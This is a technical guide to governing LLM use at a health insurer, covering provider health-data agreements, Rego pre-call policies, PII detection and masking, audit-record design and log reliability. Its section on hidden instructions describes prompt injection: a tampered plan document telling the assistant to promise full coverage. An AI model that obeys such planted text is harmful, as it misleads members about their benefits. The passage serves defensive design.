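Neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks that these cross-request checks have caught, so customers can't yet judge how much the stored text improves safety. The insurer's traffic comes to about 180 million tokens a day, or roughly 22 gigabytes of plain text over 30 days, which is cheap to store. Staff are the larger expense, because an insurer that adopts either system needs someone to read the alerts. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. The insurer's own retention rules also have to cover the stored text.

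### The same model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

Buying a Covered Model through a cloud company doesn't avoid the 30-day rule, but it can change who holds the data and whose contract applies.

- **Amazon.** Bedrock has a retention setting for each account or project. If it is `none`, AWS blocks any model that requires retention. AWS's documentation for Fable 5 says that Bedrock shares the stored text with Anthropic, but Anthropic's newer pages say the text stays inside AWS. The newer account is probably right, but the insurer should ask AWS to confirm it in writing, since AWS handles the data there. A separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, follows Anthropic's own terms and leaves the stored text with Anthropic.
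- **Google.** Google Cloud sells Claude in a version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. The manager's data terms apply.
- **Microsoft.** For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic handles the data. Customers set retention for a whole Azure subscription, so an organisation with ZDR needs a second subscription to use a Covered Model. As of late November, Foundry did not yet support EFS. OpenAI's models on Azure follow Microsoft's terms. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, wrote that Microsoft keeps prompts for up to 30 days and that OpenAI can't access them. That answer dates from February 2025, so the current contract should take precedence.

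For the insurer, these terms lead to the following choices as of early December 2026. Anthropic added models to its Covered list in June, August and November, so someone should recheck the table at every model release.

| Model and route | Send health data? | Agreement and settings | Keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's Messages API | Yes | Anthropic's BAA, with HIPAA readiness on | Batches, stored files, code execution, health details in schemas |
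| Claude Fable 5.2, same API | Not yet | Anthropic must first confirm which setups its BAA covers for this model | All health data until then |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Microsoft Foundry | Yes, if Foundry offers the model | Anthropic's BAA, plus the HIPAA configuration on the Azure subscription | Features that Anthropic's HIPAA guide excludes |
| Any Claude model, Claude Platform on AWS | No | Anthropic doesn't offer HIPAA readiness here | All health data |
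| Any Claude model, Bedrock or Google-managed | Only if the cloud company's agreement covers it | A BAA with Amazon or Google | Covered Models, until the insurer has settled who receives the stored text |
| OpenAI models, Responses or Chat Completions | Yes, if the agreement lists the endpoint | OpenAI's Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum, with ZDR on the project | Live web search, which OpenAI's BAA excludes |
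| OpenAI models, Conversations, Files, vector stores or batches | No | ZDR doesn't cover these endpoints | All health data; public plan documents are fine |

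## Writing and enforcing the checks made before a call

A table of approved models works only if the wrapper applies it to every call. Suppose the insurer's written policy includes the sentence "No member health data may go to a model without a signed health-data agreement." A careful employee could follow it, but before a program can, someone has to decide what counts as health data, what counts as a model and where to look up the agreement. Engineers call the result policy as code, meaning written rules that a policy engine (a program that takes the facts of a request and returns a decision) applies the same way every time.

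### From a sentence to a rule

"Member health data" is the hardest phrase to turn into a check, because health information is difficult to spot in free text. The insurer can mostly avoid this problem by classifying each call by its source instead of its wording. It registers the member-help assistant as an application that handles health data, and then treats every call from it as containing such data, even a question about office hours.

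"A model" must mean a full route (provider, model and endpoint), because the insurer allows health data on OpenAI's Responses endpoint but not on Conversations. "Signed" means the legal team has entered the contract in a table, along with the routes it covers and the settings it requires.

The gateway boils all this down to two facts, `health_data` and `agreement_in_force`. Here is the rule in Rego, the language of an open-source policy engine called Open Policy Agent (OPA):

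```rego
package insurer.precall
import rego.v1

default decision := {"allow": false, "reason": "FACTS_MISSING"}

decision := {"allow": true, "reason": "NO_HEALTH_DATA"} if {
    input.health_data == false
}

decision := {"allow": true, "reason": "AGREEMENT_IN_FORCE"} if {
    input.health_data == true
    input.agreement_in_force == true
}

decision := {"allow": false, "reason": "NO_HEALTH_AGREEMENT"} if {
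    input.health_data == true
    input.agreement_in_force == false
}
```

A block applies only if every line inside its braces holds. If no block applies, OPA returns the default, which denies the call. Four calls show how it works:

| Call | `health_data` | `agreement_in_force` | Decision | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's question to Claude Opus 5.5, Messages API | true | true | Allow | `AGREEMENT_IN_FORCE` |
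| Member's question to OpenAI's Conversations endpoint | true | false | Deny | `NO_HEALTH_AGREEMENT` |
| Request for a marketing slogan | false | false | Allow | `NO_HEALTH_DATA` |
| Call from an application that nobody registered | missing | true | Deny | `FACTS_MISSING` |

People use the reason code to decide what to do next. `NO_HEALTH_AGREEMENT` goes to the legal team, while `FACTS_MISSING` usually means an engineer has to fix a registration. If the provider can switch to a fallback model, the gateway has to check the fallback route too before it sends the call.

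If the first block used `not input.health_data`, which looks equivalent, the unregistered application would get through, because Rego treats a `not` expression as true when the fact is missing. A misspelt field name also counts as a missing fact, so a typo can switch off a prohibition without anyone noticing if the default is "allow", whereas it causes an outage that someone will notice if the default is "deny".

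Cedar, a policy language from AWS, catches more of these slips before launch. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Cedar policy comes with a schema listing the callers, actions and resources its rules may mention, while Rego has no equivalent. Cedar therefore suits rules about who may use which model. Rego accepts any structured facts, which helps with rules about budgets or contracts.

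Mostofa and colleagues also examined 228 public code repositories with policies in Cedar, Rego or a third language, OpenFGA. Between 41% and 56% of the developers' policies, depending on the language, failed that language's validator. After automatic repair, 99–100% of the policies written by language models were valid, but the Rego ones gave the expected decision on only 76–80% of test requests. Another model had written those tests, and reviewers found a few errors in a sample of them, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

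So a model can draft the insurer's rules, but a person should write the tests. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) sensibly counts a policy as correct only if it compiles, passes a style check, allows what it should allow and denies what it should deny.

### The order of the checks

| Check | The insurer's question | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
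| Caller | Which application or employee is this? | Every later rule depends on the answer |
| Model | May this caller use this route? | It takes one lookup, and a refused caller never gets a provider credential |
| Data class | Does an agreement cover this data on this route? | It needs both the caller's registration and the route |
| Purpose | Is this for helping a member or for marketing? | The same data may be allowed for one purpose and not the other |
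| Spend and rate | Is there any budget left? | Reading a counter is cheaper than scanning text that will never go out |
| Text | Does the prompt contain identifiers or hidden instructions? | This is the slowest check, since it may run models of its own |
| Tools | Which functions may the model call? | The answer depends on the caller and on what the text check found |

PayPal's gateway runs its first checks in the same order. It returns the same "not found" response whether a model doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing names. Administrators can see the real reason in the logs. The insurer may likewise want one reason code for its engineers and a vaguer message for the caller.

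A caller who can declare a purpose can pick whichever one the rules allow, so the insurer should fix the purpose when it registers each application. PayPal lets internal platforms label their calls with tags such as a workflow name, but the tags never widen what a caller may do.

The text check can send a request back to an earlier step. For example, a marketing employee might paste a claims spreadsheet into a tool registered as free of health data. If a detector finds diagnoses in the spreadsheet, the gateway should change `health_data` to true and run the agreement rule again.

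*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the gateway list only the tool functions the caller has permission to use. By default, functions that change data create a draft for a person to approve. The insurer can skip the drafts because its one tool only reads data. It should still compare the member number in each tool call with that of the logged-in member, so that the model can't look up another member's deductible by mistake.

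### Keeping decisions separate from facts

PayPal's gateway gathers the facts, OPA uses them to make a decision, and the gateway carries it out. OPA doesn't look up data or change anything itself, so it works as a pure function, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output.

For a spending decision, the gateway compiles one document listing the caller, the model, the caller's place in the organisation, the amounts already spent and each budget period's start and end dates. OPA returns "allow" or "block", along with the limit that applied and how much of each budget has been spent. The gateway then updates its counters and sends any warning emails.

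This makes rules easy to test, because an engineer can write made-up facts and compare the decision with the expected one without involving a database or provider. Sasidharan and colleagues report that PayPal's tests have to cover every policy module in production. When the company replaced its older policy code with OPA, it ran both engines side by side and checked that their decisions matched.

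It also lets people replay old decisions. If a member complains in March about a refusal in December, an engineer can load December's rules, feed in the saved facts and get the same answer. This works only if the rules depend on nothing but those facts. OPA lets a rule read the clock or fetch a web page, but a rule that does either may give a different answer in March. A replay also can't show whether the facts were right. If the contract table was out of date in December, the replay will repeat the mistake.

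### How PayPal changes its rules safely

PayPal stacks its access rules in layers, and each layer can normally only narrow what the one above allows. The company-wide catalogue comes first, followed by restrictions on individual models and then the choices of each business unit. The main exception is a pilot, a trial with an end date, which can replace the usual rules for the people enrolled in it. A new model can go to a short list of named people before everyone else. Restrictions refer to an organisation's leader, not to a list of teams, so when a team moves, its permissions move with it.

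Budgets work differently. PayPal counts each person's spending separately for every model and adds up the relevant counts when it checks a limit:

share of budget used = spending so far on the models covered ÷ limit

A new limit therefore applies to money already spent. If the insurer introduced a $50 monthly limit on its most expensive models on the 20th, an employee who had already spent $60 would be at 120% of the limit and would immediately lose access to those models, but could still use the cheaper ones.

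This is one reason PayPal starts new controls in shadow mode, without enforcing them. The insurer could run the $50 limit this way for two weeks and see how many people it would have cut off.

Shadow mode is a poor fit for the health-data rule because prohibited calls would still go out. The insurer should test the rule with invented calls to find mistakes beforehand, then enforce it from the first day.

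At PayPal, a business unit can propose changes to its own spending limits, and some of these changes need approval. Nobody can approve their own request, and an approval can be tied to the exact text the approver read, so it doesn't cover later edits. These safeguards can fail if an approver's account is compromised. In October, an attacker used a stolen token to approve a LiteLLM release.

PayPal then packages the rules and the data they depend on into a numbered version, called a bundle, which every copy of the gateway downloads. Administrators can see both the version they saved and the version in force, so someone who saves an urgent ban can check whether it has taken effect.

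### Finding personal data in a prompt

Patterns work best on data with a fixed shape. An email address has an @ sign, and the digits of many official numbers must satisfy a calculation called a checksum. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) reports that about one in ten random nine-digit numbers passes the checksum for US bank routing numbers. If the insurer's member numbers have nine random digits, a detector would mistake about a tenth of them for routing numbers. A fixed prefix on member numbers would prevent that.

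Names and addresses have no fixed format, so detecting them requires a trained model that uses the surrounding words. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on invented documents. Its patterns caught every email address but no names. After Presidio, an open-source detector that includes a trained model, was added, 12% of names and 80% of employee numbers still got through. If 10,000 of the insurer's daily questions contained a name, about 1,200 names a day would reach the provider at the same miss rate.

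Detection was probably so poor for employee numbers because each company invents its own format, and the same would be true of member numbers. But the insurer knows who is logged in, so it can search the prompt for that member's name, number and birth date. This is simpler and more reliable than using a model to detect them. The insurer then needs a trained model mainly to catch misspellings and other people's details.

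Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a detector they had built at Cisco with three others. They set each one to raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. The table shows the percentage of examples that each detector found in Nemotron, a synthetic test set from NVIDIA:

| Type of data | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
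|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Phone number | 99.6 | 99.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 |
| Social Security number | 99.4 | 98.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Credit card number | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.4 | not tested |
| Tax identification number | 99.0 | 99.9 | 87.5 | not tested |
| Bank routing code | 99.4 | 99.6 | 62.3 | not tested |

NVIDIA trained its detector on other data from the same collection, which probably helped it here. OpenAI's detector ignores business phone numbers by design, so its lower score on phone numbers is partly due to a difference in definition. Even at this strict setting, the insurer could get up to 100 false alarms a day for each type of data.

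Scores also depend heavily on which items the testers label. On another test set, AI4Privacy, the Cisco detector found 92% of the Social Security numbers labeled by Cisco but only 24% of those in the original labels. The original labels included many numbers with no nearby word to identify them, and Cisco's left most of those out. Members do sometimes type a number by itself, for instance when the assistant has just asked for one, so the insurer's scanner should also read the previous turn.

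Medical text is harder. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested several methods on nursing notes in which realistic fakes had replaced the patients' details:

| Method | Identifiers found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Model trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model on a local computer | 95.6% | 87.6% |
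| Both models together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

These figures come from the notes that Burkin used to tune the system. On notes set aside for the final test, the most thorough combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but nearly half of what it removed was harmless text. The language model ran on one graphics card and took about 0.4 seconds per note, which members would barely notice.

The language of the text also affects how much a check catches. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on synthetic text in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health information, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. But the insurer can't use a hosted model for this check, because that would send the text out before it was checked.

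### Block, redact or replace

When a detector finds sensitive data, the wrapper can block the request, redact the sensitive parts, or pseudonymise them by swapping in realistic substitutes and restoring the originals in the answer. Suppose a member of an invented health plan writes in December 2026, "I'm Maria Lopez, member 483920175, born March 14, 1961. Does my plan cover a bone density scan at my age?" Maria is 65, the age at which her plan starts covering the scan.

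| Response | What the provider receives | What Maria reads |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | A request to leave out personal details, and a phone number |
| Redact | "I'm [NAME], member [NUMBER], born [DATE]. Does my plan cover a bone density scan at my age?" | The plan covers the scan from 65, but the assistant can't tell how old she is |
| Replace with random details | "I'm Anna Reed, member 720461938, born June 2, 1974. Does my plan cover a bone density scan at my age?" | No, Maria, the plan covers it only from 65 |
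| Replace but keep the age | The same, but "born September 3, 1961" | Yes, Maria, the plan covers it |

The random birth date is the worst of these, because it produces a confident wrong answer. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, in tests scored by an automatic rater. When a task depended on facts, inventing health details did far more harm than leaving them out. In personal conversation, invented details did slightly better, because the model could still respond warmly to something specific.

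Jathanna reports that substitutes preserved meaning better than labels such as [NAME], scoring about 95% against 82% on a measure of text similarity. That measure would barely register Maria's problem, since a sentence with the wrong birth date is almost identical to one with the right date, so the insurer should compare the final answers instead.

Replacement also takes more engineering than redaction. Jathanna's system keeps two copies of each conversation, one with real details for the user and one with substitutes for the provider. If it kept only the user's copy, Maria's real name would go to the provider with her next question. Like masks, the substitutes have to stay the same on every turn, or the model may treat the same person as someone new.

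If the model calls a tool to look up the deductible for the substitute member number 720461938, the wrapper has to restore the real number first. Otherwise, if the substitute belongs to another member, Maria could see that member's figures. The insurer should draw its substitutes from numbers it will never issue.

For the insurer, the simplest approach is to send as little as possible. The application can leave out the member's name and number, since neither affects coverage, and replace a birth date in the member's text with an age. Blocking makes more sense for the marketing tool, which has no reason to handle members' details.

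Masking also misses people whom a prompt describes but doesn't name. Agyemang and colleagues included such descriptions in their test, like one of a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor, and about 95% still went out at least in part after redaction. The insurer should therefore keep requiring a health-data agreement even for masked prompts.

### Instructions hidden in supplied text

Prompt injection means placing instructions that the operator never intended in text that a model reads, such as a document or a tool's result. A tampered plan document might contain a line telling the assistant to promise full coverage. An injection screen is a classifier that looks for such instructions, and it needs to examine retrieved documents and tool results as well as the member's message. It lowers the risk but can't remove it, since classifiers make mistakes and an instruction can look much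 like ordinary text. Limiting what a misled model can do gives firmer protection. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, put permission checks in a separate program that the model couldn't influence. In their simulations, a hijacked agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when it held a general-purpose credential. Both work for a company that sells such controls, but the argument for limits doesn't depend on their numbers. If the insurer's assistant has no tool for changing an address, no hidden instruction can make it change one. It can still falsely promise coverage without a tool, so the insurer also has to check its answers.

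### Policies that no rule can settle

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for AI agents in customer service, cars and medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them, mostly with simple checks such as whether a booking belongs to the person cancelling it. The rest, such as a rule that a medical assistant should avoid offering medical judgment, concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or common sense.

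The insurer faces the same problem with "do not give medical advice." Suppose the assistant writes, "Your plan covers physical therapy without a referral, so you could start there." The first half describes a benefit, but the second might be medical advice. Two sensible nurses could disagree about whether it is, and no rule written in Rego will resolve that disagreement.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a related limit. If a model can produce any text, a filter can be perfect only when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. They show that no such algorithm exists for certain idealised policies about truth or about the effects of a text. Real answers have a maximum length, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the insurer, and it doesn't show how often a filter would be wrong. Even so, a policy of this kind should, as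 they advise, state how many errors the organisation will accept, under what conditions, and who reviews them.

An organisation can sometimes replace a vague policy with a narrower one that code can enforce. The insurer could add a "symptoms" button that always leads to its nurse line, with no model involved. Members will still type symptoms into the chat box, so people will still have to interpret the original policy.

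The medical director is the obvious person to define medical advice, with help from the compliance team. Their definition would include examples of what does and doesn't count, and nurses would use it to label a sample of real answers. The director would settle the disputed cases and choose the acceptable error rate. At the insurer's volume, even a limit of one answer in 2,000 would allow 50 answers containing medical advice every day.

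## Deciding what each audit record must contain

An audit record is the stored entry for one call. The nurses who label real answers for medical advice, and anyone who later has to find out what happened on a call, can only work with what the insurer has kept. The easiest way to choose the record's fields is to start with the people who will read it.

Suppose a member complains in March that she has been billed for a second MRI after the assistant told her in December that her plan would pay for it. The complaints officer needs the exact words she read. An auditor checking the health-data rule needs to know only whether a contract covered the API call. If someone has tampered with a plan document, the incident team needs a list of every answer that drew on it.

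| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what purpose? | Application, member's code, purpose, time |
| What went to the provider? | Prompt after any masking, parameters, ID and version of each plan document |
| Which model answered? | Provider, endpoint, model requested, model named in the response |
| What did the model write, and what did the member read? | Answer received, answer shown, stop reason |
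| Which rules ran? | Policy version, facts, decision, reason code |
| Which scanners ran, and what did they return? | Name, version, status, score, threshold |
| What happened next, and did anyone overrule it? | Action taken, then the person, time and reason for any override |
| Which other calls belong with this one? | Request ID, attempt number, trace ID, conversation ID |

### A complete record

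Here is the record for the member's MRI question. All the values are invented, including the model identifiers, and the long codes are shortened.

```json
{
  "schema_version": 4,
  "request_id": "gw-5e1c07",
  "attempt": 1,
  "trace_id": "4b7d19",
  "conversation_id": "conv-2209",
  "time": "2026-12-04T15:02:11Z",
  "caller": {"application": "member-help", "member_code": "u-91kd7"},
  "purpose": "member_help",
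  "provider": "anthropic",
  "endpoint": "messages",
  "model_requested": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "model_answered": "claude-opus-5-5-build-2",
  "parameters": {"max_tokens": 600, "stream": true},
  "prompt": {"hash": "a41f93", "text_ref": "store/5e1c07/prompt"},
  "documents": [
    {"id": "gold-imaging", "version": "2026-03", "passage": 12},
    {"id": "gold-approvals", "version": "2026-01", "passage": 4}
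  ],
  "policy": {
    "version": "precall-118",
    "facts": {"health_data": true, "agreement_in_force": true},
    "decision": "allow",
    "reason": "AGREEMENT_IN_FORCE"
  },
  "scans": [
    {"name": "injection", "version": "2.3", "target": "prompt",
     "status": "ok", "score": 0.04, "threshold": 0.80},
    {"name": "unsupported-claims", "version": "1.9", "target": "answer",
     "status": "ok", "score": 0.91, "threshold": 0.70},
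    {"name": "toxicity", "version": "5.0", "target": "answer",
     "status": "timeout", "score": null, "threshold": 0.60}
  ],
  "action": "showed_plan_passages",
  "answer_received": {"hash": "77c0be", "text_ref": "store/5e1c07/received"},
  "answer_shown": {"hash": "d2915a", "text_ref": "store/5e1c07/shown"},
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "tokens": {"input": 1500, "output": 300}
}
```

The record contains two answers because the second scanner flagged the model's answer, and the wrapper showed the member the plan passages instead. If the insurer stored only the model's answer, the complaints officer would wrongly conclude that the member had read the promise in it.

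The scanner's version and threshold matter as much as its score. The sample log entry for llmshieldr, a scanning package for the R programming language, contains the policy's name, the rule that matched and a risk score of 0.3. It has no threshold or rule version, so someone reading it a year later couldn't tell how close 0.3 was to triggering a block. The entry usefully includes a count of errors made by the reviewing model. In the insurer's record, the toxicity score is `null` because the scanner timed out, and a zero would look like a clean result.

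The record has no override field, because overrides usually happen after the record is written. If a nurse reviews the flagged answer the next day and decides it was fine, the wrapper should add a new entry with the same request ID, her name and her reason. Editing the original entry would erase the record of what the wrapper did at the time.

Document IDs are useful only if the insurer keeps the old documents. If it overwrites `gold-imaging` each January, the version number in a December record will refer to a document that no longer exists.

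The hashes let someone confirm that a stored copy is unchanged. Short questions, like member numbers, can be guessed and checked against their hashes. The insurer should therefore include a secret key when computing the hashes, so that only someone with the key can check a guess.

### Why rerunning the question won't settle a dispute

An engineer can replay the policy decision from the saved facts and rules but can't reliably reproduce the model's answer, for three reasons.

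A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Some APIs accept a seed, a number meant to make those picks repeatable, but according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, reusing a seed only makes the same result "more likely". Even when the software always picks the most probable token, that token can change because the provider's servers process many customers' requests together and the mix affects rounding. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

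The model may also have changed. A general model name can point to one version in December and another in March, so the record includes the model name from the response as well as the one from the request. This can still miss a change, because a provider can alter its filters or serving software without renaming the model.

Finally, providers retire old versions. After that, nobody outside the company can run the model at all.

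If the model makes a false promise one time in fifty, a single rerun will look fine 98% of the time, and the insurer might wrongly tell the member that she misremembered. Reruns are more useful for estimating how common a fault is. If the rate hasn't changed, an incident team that runs the stored prompt 200 times can expect to see the false promise about four times. That still wouldn't establish what this member read, so the insurer has to store the text of any answer that someone may dispute, which for the member-help assistant means every answer.

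### Using OpenTelemetry's field names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that tools from different companies can read it. It calls the record of one operation, such as a model call, a span, and the linked spans of one job a trace. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to many of the insurer's fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists these among others:

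| Insurer's field | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|
| `provider` | `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| `model_requested`, `model_answered` | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| `max_tokens` | `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` |
| `conversation_id` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| `stop_reason` | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| `tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
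| `documents` | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, which requires no version |
| Text of the prompt and answer | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Name and score of a scan on the answer | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` |
| Scanner version and threshold | None in the list |
| Purpose, policy version, reason code, override | None in the list |

Most of the missing names are ones an auditor cares about. The insurer can add them under its own prefix, as in `insurer.policy.version`.

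These conventions are not stable. *OpenTelemetry News* (Datadog, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them into a separate repository in June so that they could change without waiting for the main release schedule. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21. On December 4, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in it still had "Development" status, which means names can change. For example, OpenTelemetry has already renamed `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` to `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and removed `gen_ai.prompt` without a direct replacement.

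The insurer should therefore keep its own field names in the audit record and translate them into OpenTelemetry's when it sends data to a dashboard. If OpenTelemetry then renames a field, the change will break a chart but leave years of records readable. PayPal similarly adds new fields to its usage record format without changing old ones.

Token counts also need converting to a common definition, because OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count and Anthropic reports them separately. If a follow-up question sends 6,000 tokens, 5,000 of them from the cache, OpenAI's figure is 6,000 and Anthropic's main figure is 1,000. Holloran recommends adding up Anthropic's separate counts before storing the total, as OpenTelemetry's definition requires. Otherwise, the Anthropic call looks far smaller on a chart than the same call to OpenAI.

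Two default settings can leave gaps in an audit log built on OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's guidance to tool makers is to leave out prompts and answers unless the customer opts in, so a team may discover during its first complaint that it has stored no text. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed but not for finding one member's call, so the audit log has to include every call, even if the dashboard uses one in a hundred.

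### How PayPal lost records

PayPal's gateway originally put each usage event in a queue in the control service's memory and sent it on later. Sasidharan and colleagues report that this design lost data silently in four situations:

- The queue was full.
- The service had tried to send an event several times and given up.
- A copy of the service shut down.
- The user disconnected before the token counts arrived at the end of the answer.

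Several of these are most likely when traffic is high or parts of the system are restarting, so a log like this tends to have gaps just when an incident team needs it.

PayPal fixed most of the problem by moving the record to the access log of Envoy, the proxy that carries the traffic. Envoy writes an entry for every request, including those that it rejects, that users abandon or that arrive while the control service is down. The control service supplies the caller and the cost, the filter inside Envoy supplies the token counts, and a separate program on the same machine sends each line to PayPal's data warehouse. A gateway crash can't erase a line that is already on the machine's disk.

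Envoy can still lose entries in a hard crash, because it buffers them and writes them out every few seconds. At the insurer's average of 1.2 calls a second, a five-second interval between writes would put about six records at risk. PayPal can also lose a few seconds of unsent entries if a whole machine fails.

The delivery system may send the same line twice, so PayPal removes duplicates by request ID. The gateway creates that ID and ignores any ID from the caller. Otherwise, a caller could reuse an old ID and make a new call look like a duplicate.

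PayPal ran the old and new systems side by side to compare their records. Envoy was also discarding the control service's data because a setting didn't list it as allowed, which left the affected columns empty. Only an end-to-end test with a real copy of Envoy caught the problem. The insurer should run a similar test by sending a known question through the whole wrapper and checking every field of the resulting record.

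PayPal's record is for tracking usage and cost. Its published fields include the caller, model, tokens, price and outcome, but no text, scanner results or policy version. The insurer can use the same delivery method, but it needs more fields and a separate way to save the text. Since its wrapper already holds each answer for scanning, it can save the answer before showing it to the member. A crash might then leave a record of an answer the member never saw, which is easier to deal with than having no record of an answer they read.

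Even a careful design needs a check for missing records. An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry (2026) notes in introducing *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal*. The insurer can compare its daily record count with the provider's usage figures. If Anthropic counts 100,000 calls and the log has 99,600, the other 400 either lost their records or bypassed the wrapper.

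### Interrupted, blocked and repeated calls

If a member closes the app halfway through an answer, the record should contain the part that reached her and mark the answer as interrupted. Token counts often arrive only at the end of a stream, so if they never arrive, the wrapper should leave them empty rather than record a zero, which would suggest that the call was free.

Blocked requests need records too. They have no answer or token count, but the caller, policy version and reason code are enough to reveal a misconfigured application or someone probing the rules. Logging the text of a blocked request can be a problem, because the request may have been blocked for containing data that the insurer doesn't want stored. When a marketing employee pastes in a claims spreadsheet, the log should keep the reason and a keyed hash, but not the spreadsheet.

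Retries are easy to miss because providers' client libraries often retry automatically. OpenTelemetry's convention uses one span for the whole operation, including automatic retries. That span accurately measures how long the member waited, but an auditor also needs to know about each attempt, because each one may have sent her question out again, possibly to a different provider. The insurer should write one record per attempt and remove duplicates by request ID and attempt number together. Using the request ID alone would delete the second attempt as a copy of the first.

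### Joining the steps of one question

A question about the deductible takes two model calls with a database lookup in between. All the steps share a trace ID:

| Step | What its record adds |
|---|---|
| Search the plan documents | IDs and versions of the passages found |
| First model call | Stop reason `tool_use` and the function requested |
| Deductible lookup | The member number used and the figure returned |
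| Second model call | The final answer and the stop reason `end_turn` |
| Scans of the answer | Scores and the action taken |

If the assistant gives the wrong deductible, an engineer can follow the trace to see whether the database returned the wrong figure or the model misread the right one. The conversation ID links this question to the member's earlier ones.

The application has to pass the trace ID along at every step. If a developer forgets, the two model calls look unrelated, though the wrapper can often link them by the tool call's ID, which appears in the first response and again in the second request. The tool's lookup needs its own logging code because it runs in the application and never passes through the gateway.

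The wrapper can't time the steps that run on the provider's servers. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends OpenTelemetry traces to customers' monitoring tools. The beta covers the Messages API and Managed Agents, among others. These traces could fill in some of the missing steps, but they can't include the insurer's policy decisions, which Anthropic never receives.

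### Where to keep the text

The insurer can put the full text in the main log, store no text, or keep the text in a separate encrypted store and log only a reference to it.

| Design | Can it settle a dispute over wording? | Who can read members' questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in the log | Yes | Everyone with access to the log |
| Metadata only | Only if someone has an exact copy to compare with the hash | Nobody |
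| Metadata plus an encrypted text store | Yes, if the text and its key survive | Only staff who may decrypt it |

Full-text logging is the simplest option and makes debugging quick, because an engineer can search for a phrase and find the call. It suits a test system with made-up members. In production, it would let everyone who investigates a slow server read members' health questions.

Logging only metadata is reasonable for the marketing tool, because few people will dispute a draft slogan and a log without text can't leak any. It is a poor choice for the assistant, because the complaints officer would have a hash and two document IDs but couldn't tell what the member read.

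OpenTelemetry recommends the third design for production systems with sensitive data, and it suits the insurer best. Engineers can use the metadata every day, while a complaints officer can decrypt the text of a single call. The insurer can also delete the text on a different schedule from the rest of the record. The drawback is that a second system can fail, so a nightly job should check that the references in the log still lead to text. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet standardized how to record these references, so the sample record uses its own field, `text_ref`.

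The metadata still needs protection. A member's code beside a document called `fertility-benefits` reveals nearly as much as her question would.

### How much space the records take

At about four characters a token, 1,500 tokens of input take up 6 KB and 300 tokens of output take up 1.2 KB. With about 2 KB of metadata, that makes roughly 9 KB, or 10 KB with a little room to spare:

100,000 calls × 10 KB = 1 GB a day, or 365 GB a year

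Cloud storage typically costs two or three cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping a full year of records would cost around $10 a month. Storing only the metadata would take 200 MB a day but save very little money. The insurer should decide whether to keep the text based on privacy and the likelihood of disputes.

Long conversations take more space because each request resends the earlier turns. If every earlier turn adds 350 tokens, a ten-turn conversation resends 15,750 tokens in total, which adds about 63 KB to the 100 KB that ten separate questions would need. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would add far more.

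The insurer can avoid most of this by storing each message, system prompt and plan passage once and listing their IDs in the record. Each call then adds only the question and the answer, about 1.4 KB, and the daily total falls to around 340 MB. To reconstruct a prompt, an engineer reassembles the pieces and checks the result against the stored hash. If they don't match, a piece has changed or gone missing, and the insurer can no longer prove what it sent. At these prices, storing the full prompt is safer for short conversations, and storing pieces separately makes sense mainly for long agent sessions.

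## Protecting the log, and how long the law requires it to be kept

A stored answer settles a dispute only if both sides believe nobody has changed it. When the member complains in March about her second MRI, the insurer will rely on a record it wrote itself and has held for three months. In that time an engineer could have edited the answer, or an attacker could have removed the entries that revealed a break-in. The log also holds the most sensitive text in the system, so the insurer has to control who reads it and decide when to delete it.

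### How a hash chain exposes a change

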